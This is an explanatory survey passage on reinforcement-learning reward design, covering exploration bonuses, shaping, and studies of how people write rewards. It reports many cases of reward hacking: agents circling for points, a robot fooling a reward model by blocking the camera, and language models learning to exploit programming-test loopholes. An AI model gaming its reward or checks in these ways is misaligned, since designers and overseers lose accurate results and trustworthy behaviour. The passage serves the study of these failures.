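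The method is reliable, but it needs one set of values per state-action pair, so a task with 200 pairs requires 200 sets of 200 values each. So far, it works only with tables. It also visits all pairs as evenly as it can, including those with large penalties, and assumes that the agent can always reach any state from any other.

Some rewards may never become visible, whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) protects the agent against the worst case by using pessimistic estimates for rewards it has never observed. The agent still has to revisit the states with these rewards for a while, because the rewards might be observable. The algorithm therefore keeps one model for exploring and another for acting cautiously. Like its predecessor, it needs explicit counts and works only when the states can be listed.

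### Rare answers in language-model training

Language models that learn to reason often have a sparse reward as well. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it directly. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) adapts upper confidence bounds to this setting.

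The first experiment compared a model in training with its base model, the same model before training, giving each the same number of attempts at the training problems. The model in training solved problems faster at first but ended up solving fewer in total. As it concentrated on answers that worked for some problems, its answers to the unsolved problems also became less varied, even though it had received no reward on them.

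Counting whole chains of reasoning would be useless, because there are exponentially many of them and almost none recur. Final answers are much easier to count. Even after many attempts, the base model had produced fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. Song and colleagues therefore gave each answer $a$ to a problem $x$ the bonus

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

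where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given that answer to that problem during training. The bonus is 1 for the first occurrence, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.

A model could get this bonus by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning. To prevent this, the program masks the final answer when it updates the model. The bonus can then make the reasoning that led to a rare answer more likely, but it can't directly make the model more likely to write that answer after a given chain of reasoning.

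Song and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on competition mathematics. The plain bonus helped both models solve more of the training problems. On new problems, only one model improved significantly, and only when trained on the easier set. They explain that the usual reason for an upper confidence bound doesn't apply here. A slot machine that fails once may pay next time, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong, so repeating it because its count is still low wastes training.

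Song and colleagues got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until its fourth occurrence and a negative one after that. If all the attempts in a batch are correct, the program drops the bonus, which would otherwise penalise the model for correct answers. The subtraction resembles Sun and colleagues' correction to RND but works differently, because Song and colleagues' learner adjusts the probabilities of whole attempts and has no table of starting values. On average, a constant doesn't change the learner's updates, but it does control the balance between encouraging rare answers and discouraging common ones.

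This version improved test results on both models. It also had higher pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, for most values of $k$ up to 32. Under ordinary training, one model's test results got worse as training went on, and this version reduced that decline. The averages come from three runs per method.

A bonus for rare answers doesn't guarantee variety in the finished model, which could earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer in every attempt and switching to another in the next round. Song and colleagues tried penalizing repetition within a batch. If five of eight attempts give the same answer, each of the five receives a penalty of 4/8, while an answer that occurs once receives none. With this penalty, the model gave an average of 5.4 different answers in eight attempts at an unsolved problem, compared with 4.8 without any bonus and 4.9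 with the bonus for rare answers. On solved problems, all three versions averaged 2.3.

With the penalty for repetition, the model solved fewer problems during training than with the bonus, but it did better at the end of training when given many attempts. The choice depends on whether the user wants one good answer or several different ones to check. Both methods require a program to verify answers and a manageable number of possible answers, and Song and colleagues tested them only on problems that the model answers in a single turn.

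In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted the different states a model passed through in a single chain of reasoning before answering, treating the last few tokens (pieces of words) as its current state. Rewarding this count directly led to reward hacking. They instead looked for what limited the count, and found that it rose with the length of the reasoning, with a correlation above 0.96.

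Long chains are rare at the start of training, because the model has some chance of stopping at every token. If that chance is 0.1%, about 37% of chains reach 1,000 tokens but only about one in 22,000 reaches 10,000. The new reward therefore penalises a wrong answer if its reasoning is shorter than a target length:

$$R_{\text{len}} = -\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the chain and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Correct answers and long wrong ones receive no length penalty, so this term never raises a wrong answer's reward above a correct one's. A separate penalty for repeated phrases stops the model from reaching the target by padding.

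The method improved results over standard training by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others. Unlike a count-based bonus, the length penalty doesn't fade as the model gains experience. It also depends on the designers' belief that a model should have thought longer about a problem it got wrong, so it is closer to a shaping reward than to optimism about the unknown.

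## Reports of agents that learned the wrong behaviour

Reports of agents that learned the wrong behaviour show how a reward can fail but not how often, because people seldom write up shaped rewards that work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known examples as typically benign, but this may be because most of them come from games and simulators, where an agent could do little damage. The stories also change as people retell them, and for the three best-known cases, different versions lead to different conclusions about whether potential-based shaping would have helped.

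### Rewards that an agent can collect again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen quotes their description of the first experiments, in which the agent received a reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

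In Parr's lecture, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent may circle because turning towards the goal is risky. Forbes and colleagues describe small circles near the goal. Neither version matches the passage that Klassen quotes. A designer who had heard Parr's version might reduce the reward for balancing, which would not fix the original fault.

If the bicycle earns 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect reward by riding in circles. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so it earns 60 for every lap of 188 metres. If it also loses 1 for each metre it moves away, it earns nothing over a full lap.

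Circling wasn't necessarily the best policy, even under the faulty reward. Riding straight at the goal earns 1 per metre and a lap averages 0.32 per metre, so circling earns more only if the agent discounts the future lightly enough for later laps to make up the difference. The agent may have found the best policy for its reward or just settled on the first behaviour that earned something.

Klassen gives a simplified version without discounting, in which circling certainly increases the total reward. The bicycle is on a row of four cells. Each move between cells gives a reward of −1, and the step from the last cell to the goal gives 100.

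| Reward | One move forward and one back | Straight to the goal from the first cell |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −2 | 97 |
| 3 added for each forward move | +1 | 106 |
| Potential that rises by 3 per cell | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, each extra trip back and forth adds 1 to the total, so the agent always gains by delaying the finish. The potential also adds 3 for a forward move but subtracts 3 for a backward one, so each round trip lowers the total by 2, as it did before shaping. Parr concludes from this that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

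In the second famous case, a football-playing robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Forbes and colleagues attribute the story to the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), the publication people usually link to the robot, doesn't report any such behaviour, and its scoring system would have made vibrating a poor strategy for any team that could score.

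Andre and Teller evolved their players with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines whole programs and keeps the better ones. They rewarded players for getting near the ball and for kicking it, because early teams never scored. But they scaled each reward term so that it outweighed all the less important terms combined. Kicking could earn at most 0.01 over a whole game, however many times a player touched the ball, while a single goal earned 1.

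At the 1998 RoboCup tournament, the team won one game, drew one and lost one, and finished behind 17 others. The paper therefore documents hints that did not come from a potential function and still worked tolerably well. The vibrating robot may have belonged to an earlier version or a different project. A fixed reward per touch could produce that behaviour, since the total reward has no upper limit, but the evidence that it happened is second-hand.

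A designer can encourage possession with a potential that is higher in states where the robot has the ball. The robot then gets a reward for gaining the ball and a penalty of about the same size for losing it, so it gains nothing by tapping the ball away and fetching it back.

Agents can learn to loop even when no reward has been added to the game's own scoring. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention agents in the Atari games *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist* that repeat a poor route to collect a small recurring reward.

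### When the task reward itself is wrong

The third case, a boat-racing game, belongs with those Atari games, although people often cite it as a failure of shaping. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, in which players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

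The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more points than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as many points.

In OpenAI's account, the score was the task reward $R$, and there was no separate reward for finishing that the points for targets could have distorted. DeepMind (2020) instead describes those points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. If that were right, making the points potential-based would have fixed the problem. Under OpenAI's account, potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the optimal policy for $R$, whatever $R$ is.

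Suppose a normal race returns 1,000 and the lagoon returns 1,200, and the designer adds a potential based on progress along the course, with a value of −300 at the starting line. Both returns rise by 300, so the lagoon is still ahead by 200. The added reward might lead the agent to drive the course properly at first, but an agent that kept learning would still do better in the lagoon.

The direct fix is to reward finishing the race instead of hitting targets. This makes the reward sparse again, so shaping with a potential based on progress becomes useful. The task reward is now correct, and potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal under it.

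OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human players, who nearly all try to finish, or from a small amount of human feedback. Feedback can fail too, because the agent then optimises a model of what people approve of. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. Pan and colleagues cite agents that trained against a fixed model of human preferences in *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other games, and ended up with high predicted scores but low real ones.

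### Attempts that go on too long or end too soon

If most steps earn a reward, an agent gains by making the attempt last. Pan and colleagues found an example in *River Raid*, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane up a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents discovered a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, so it can't crash, while the game clock keeps running. Pan and colleagues also describe a game of hide-and-seek in which the researchers had set no penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

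Whether long rallies in Pong are a failure depends on whether the designer wanted someone to win. One agent, which had learned its reward from human judgements, kept hitting the ball back and forth and never tried to win the point. Pan and colleagues list this as reward hacking. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) also reports long rallies, between two agents rewarded only for experiences they couldn't predict, but counts them among the useful behaviours the agents learned.

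Penalizing most steps creates the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. In one case, a constant penalty made jumping into a pit better than walking to the goal. A potential can help with either problem only if the designer added the per-step reward or penalty as a hint. A constant potential that drops to zero at the end of the episode can then safely replace it. In *River Raid*, survival was the task that Pan and colleagues had set, so no potential would have got the plane moving.

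### Novelty that never runs out

Exploration bonuses and optimistic values rely on the unfamiliar becoming familiar. Random noise breaks this assumption, and researchers usually illustrate the problem with a television that displays random images.

An exploration bonus can equal the agent's surprise, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened next. In an ordinary corridor, the model learns what each step does, so $p$ rises to 1 and the bonus falls to 0. But if a button switches a television to one of 1,000 equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 0.001, so the bonus for pressing the button stays at about 6.9 forever.

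Counting visits helps only if the images repeat. With 1,000 channels, the agent has seen each one about ten times after 10,000 presses, so with a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ another press still earns about 0.32. If every image is new static, every count is 1 and the bonus never shrinks.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem, in which unpredictable noise distracts agents rewarded for prediction error, to the first such agents in 1991. A later method restricted the predictions to things the agent can affect. This let the agent ignore a television playing by itself, but the method failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control, because it could then affect what the television showed.

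*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* put a television in a simulated maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Random network distillation (RND) was partly a response to this, since its predictor imitates a fixed, deterministic network. But each new frame of static is still an image the predictor has never trained on. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent searched for a red box and could watch static at any time on a television it carried. Of the moments the experimenters compared, watching static earned the largest bonus.

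*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the size of this effect in a grid world where a television in one room showed noise the agents couldn't influence. The world had 371 states, including the television's different images. One group of agents used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with an RND bonus. The other used SGCRL, which trains an agent to reach a given goal and has no novelty bonus.

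| | PPO with RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all states visited | 91% | 36% |
| Fall in success rate because of the television | about 11% | about 8% |

The PPO agents spent two to four times as long in the television's room as the SGCRL agents, even after finding the goal. Their high coverage, normally a sign of good exploration, came mostly from looking at noise. Yet their success rate fell only slightly more than that of the agents without a bonus, probably because the detour does little harm in a small grid.

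Experimenters installed all of these televisions to cause trouble. Forbes and colleagues mention an unplanned case from 2023. A programmer training an agent to play *Pokémon* with an exploration bonus ran into a version of the same problem because the game's bushes are naturally noisy.

Forbes and colleagues also note that RND can make agents visibly "risk seeking" once they have used up the easy bonuses. This is probably because dangerous states stay unfamiliar. If an agent usually dies within a few steps of approaching a monster, it gets very little experience near monsters, while it passes through safe rooms thousands of times. The largest remaining bonuses are then in states that tend to end the attempt.

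Even without noise or danger, an agent may pursue a bonus over its task, as when agents in DoorKey dawdled on the way to the goal. Forbes and colleagues proposed subtracting the bonus later, so that the agent gains nothing in the long run from dawdling or watching television. Their guarantee doesn't cover most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching situations that leave it many options, because these bonuses depend on what the agent does afterwards.

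### What counts as a hackable reward

So far reward hacking has meant high reward from behaviour that the designer did not intend. Skalse and colleagues turned this into a formal definition that doesn't refer to intentions. It compares a proxy, the reward that the agent receives, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

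where $J$ is a policy's expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, when the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes gives a better result and a worse one the same reward, but it never gives the worse one more.

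A small change in the true values can make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

All this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that left out the kitchen can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning the kitchen every time is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, while cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both. The proxy and the true reward were an unhackable pair, but allowing random choices makes them hackable.

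Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow all random policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs non-trivially from the true reward.

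Potential-based shaping meets this standard if the task reward is the true reward, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

An ordinary bonus can make a reward hackable even when it does no harm. In the earlier ten-cell corridor example, a bonus of 0.01 for each "right" left walking straight to the goal as the best policy. An agent that paces forever without finishing has a true return of 0 and collects 0.90 in bonuses. An agent that tosses a coin at every step eventually finishes, so its true return is slightly higher, about 0.04, but its total with bonuses is only about 0.52. The shaped reward is hackable because it ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

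Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also say that, with some care, people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what designers worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

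With the coin-tosser as the reference policy in the corridor, the bonus of 0.01 is now acceptable, because the best policy for the shaped reward has a true return of 0.91. The larger bonus of 0.1 is hackable, because its best policy never reaches the goal and so does worse than tossing a coin. This definition separates harmless bonuses from harmful ones, but to apply it the designer has to know what the best policy for the proxy reward would do, which is usually not foreseen.

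### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues studied faulty rewards through an experiment rather than anecdotes. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for tasks in four simulators, which covered road traffic, an epidemic, *River Raid* and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. They trained agents on each proxy, using neural networks whose size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

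| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
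| *River Raid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *River Raid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars that merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the other drivers, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, because this can raise the average speed, which the agent is rewarded for. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten slow down to 15 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine drive at 20 and the average is 18, even though the car on the ramp never reaches its destination.

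The experiments also tested measures of capability other than network size. In another traffic test, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In *River Raid*, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. The table counts that proxy as harmless because larger networks did not make the results worse, so the number of harmful proxies depends on which kind of capability the experimenter varies.

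Most of the harmful proxy rewards looked reasonable. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 attempts for each agent they checked, and found a positive correlation in every environment except the one that used speed as a proxy for commuting time. A designer who tested a new reward on a half-trained agent's behaviour could easily conclude that the reward was safe.

The researchers wrote these proxies in order to study failure, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in general. Some of the true rewards are also open to dispute. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more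 overall. That is a failure for a patient who can't afford the treatment, but many doctors would choose the proxy.

The sudden changes are harder to dismiss, because they mean that good results with a small network may not hold for a larger one. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar unexpected result in a standard task where a simulated two-legged runner has to move fast. A better-optimised agent learned to turn cartwheels, and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

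Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors meant to identify bad policies without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller network that a person had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. All three scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. On the epidemic task, one scored 45% and another 88%, and a user could not have known in advance from the results which one to trust.

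Later work on language models suggests that a capable model trained with a faulty reward does not always learn to hack it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to the next. When they trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised hacking much more readily. If their explanation is right, two models can respond quite differently to the same loophole because of what each had learned before.

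## Studies of the people who design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how often competent designers write a faulty reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, they watched 30 people design a reward for a small task, simple enough that a computer could work out the best policy for any reward they wrote. More than half of the rewards failed.

### Thirty designers and four numbers

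The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, meaning that they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour and received \$40, plus \$10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid hunger on as many of the 200 steps as possible, so the true reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The designers could choose four reward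 values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as long as the best policy for the true reward did. With food and water close together, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 passed for every placement of food and water, so the other 16 (53%) did not describe the task correctly.

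One participant submitted the following reward.

| State | True reward | Submitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

A rough calculation shows why it fails. Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back, turning round early if it becomes thirsty on the way. It becomes thirsty about ten steps after drinking, on average. If the food is three steps away, the agent spends about 2.7 steps walking there, 7.3 eating and 2.7 walking back, and earns about 0.67 per step. If the food is nine steps away, it spends 6.1 steps walking there, 3.9 eating and 6.1 walking back, and earns about 0.41 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns about 0.5 per step, so when the food is far away the best policy is never to eat. The same participant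 had remarked during the session that an agent might rather collect positive rewards at the water than look for food.

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider overlooking this the main cause of the invalid rewards. The submitted reward above is reasonable as a ranking, since being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. It fails because the agent can collect the 0.5 on every step, like the bonus for each "right" in the ten-cell corridor.

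A potential that is higher when the agent isn't thirsty would have avoided this, because the agent couldn't gain extra reward by waiting at the water. But a potential-based reward depends on the states before and after a step, so four fixed numbers can't express it. The study therefore measures how well people shape rewards freely, not how well they would choose a potential.

Although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward without shaping, 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

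### Rewards that suit one learner

Designing rewards by trial and error can also produce overfit rewards. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings. To see how easily this happens, they trained Q-learners on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty, with ten agents per reward and 2,000 attempts per agent.

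One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, it kept agents fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the range was 5,000 to 20,000. These are 90% bounds on the average over 1,000 repetitions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also ranked all the rewards at each discount factor and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 for the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. If we ignore ties, two random rewards came in the same order in both rankings about 53% of the time. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since each reward's rank depended on only ten agents and many rewards probably performed almost equally well.

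Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 participant-written rewards that were valid at least in the easy layouts. With DDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, one reward kept the agent fed for 232,055 of a million steps, but with A2C, another standard algorithm, the same reward kept it fed for only 107. For A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward without shaping.

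Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfit under a fairly broad definition. A participant counted as overfitting if, with any of three standard algorithms, a reward they had discarded beat their final one by more than 20,000 fed steps in a million. Someone who had tried four rewards could therefore fail in any of nine comparisons, some with algorithms they had never used. The result shows that the chosen rewards often transferred badly, but not that they were bad choices for the participants' own set-ups.

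Overfitting also makes published comparisons less reliable. If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and then use it to test a second, the first has an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps the learner. Potential-based shaping already separates the two as $R$ and $F$.

### Rewards in published driving research

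Experienced researchers who have more than an hour to design a reward make similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, and studied ten of them in detail with help from their authors. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

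At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes could also discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, including eight of these 13. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether shaping preserved the best policy.

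Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make without settling on a learning algorithm.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to act, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| Preferences | A trip that people consider worse earns more |
| Risk | Taking a gamble that people would refuse earns more than declining it |
| Loopholes | A trained agent's bad habit increases its return |
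| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward to make an agent perform better |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits part of the problem |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

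The check on preferences needs only two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the second. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a crash, and the full trip is 10 kilometres long. The trip that ends in a crash returns $5-3=2$ and staying parked returns 0, so the reward fails the check because it ranks the crash higher.

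Raising the penalty to 20 fixes the order, since the crash now returns −15. The check on risk then asks how likely a crash can be before driving becomes worse than staying parked. If $p$ is the chance of a successful trip, worth 10 points, the two are equal when

$$10p - 15(1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.6$$

Under this reward, a car that crashes on four trips in ten therefore scores the same as a parked one. It completes one and a half trips for every half-trip that ends in a crash, or 20 kilometres per crash. In this simple scheme, driving always breaks even when the number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty in points, so a designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

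Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine of the ten papers. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher than staying parked. All nine gave driving a higher score than staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. For the most cautious reward, the break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for such drivers. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

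These figures describe the rewards, not the cars' behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the trained agents, perhaps because trial and error had removed them. A low crash penalty can also help training, because an untrained car crashes often and, with a realistic penalty, may learn that driving is never worthwhile and stop moving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves, so that the low penalty acts only as temporary shaping.

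### How the work grows

Each term added to a reward makes good weights harder to find. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while meeting up to three other requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, in every combination.

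| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored the requirements when the penalties were low and neglected the goal when they were high. An experienced designer or a search over a finer grid might have found a combination that worked, but each run took three million steps. Roy and colleagues instead let the designer state the desired frequencies, which the designer already knows, rather than guess the penalties. Their program raises the penalty for a requirement while the agent violates it and lowers the penalty once the agent complies.

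Writing a separate reward for each environment can also help, because a single reward usually has to work in many environments, and correcting it for one often makes it worse for another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write separate rewards and used statistical inference to combine them into one. They compared this with designing a single reward for all environments, in a study of grid navigation with 30 people and a study of a simulated robot arm with 60. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the shortfall from the best possible return in new environments was 69.8% smaller.

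The participants were online workers who adjusted sliders to reproduce a path on the screen, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. In tests with three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not significant.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that helps designers find environments in which their reward would fail. The program treats the designer's current reward as evidence about the true one, assuming it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer has already seen. It then proposes the environment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the true reward. Sometimes this environment looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward still made the car crash.

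He and Dragan tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds, in environments chosen by the program, at random, or by how crowded the road was. The program's choices led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in environments that the experts hadn't seen. Because the number of rounds was fixed, the study shows that the program led to better rewards for the same number of revisions, but not that it saved time. The method needs a simulator and a fast planner, because it has to predict how the car would behave under many possible rewards.

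### A score for agreement with people

More recent work gives designers a score for each reward before they train anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward rank the same examples of behaviour. When neither ranking has ties, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

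where $P$ is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. This is Kendall's tau again, and the full formula also allows for ties.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4. Under this reward, the gamble therefore ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the score is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

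Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the examples in each pair start the same way and never end. The designer can therefore add a potential without making a sound reward look worse. If the examples do end, the potential must be zero at the end, as in the proofs for episodic tasks.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who saw two rewards for Hungry Thirsty at a time and had to pick the one that would train better agents. The practitioners also had a ranking of 12 examples, supposedly from an expert on the task. Each participant worked under all three conditions in the table. Participants rated their own workload, and lower ratings are better.

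| Information about the rewards | Correct choices | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing. With it, they took about half as long on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The times also exclude the work of ranking the examples. The ranking came from the true measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

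Because choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, where an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score, updated after every change.

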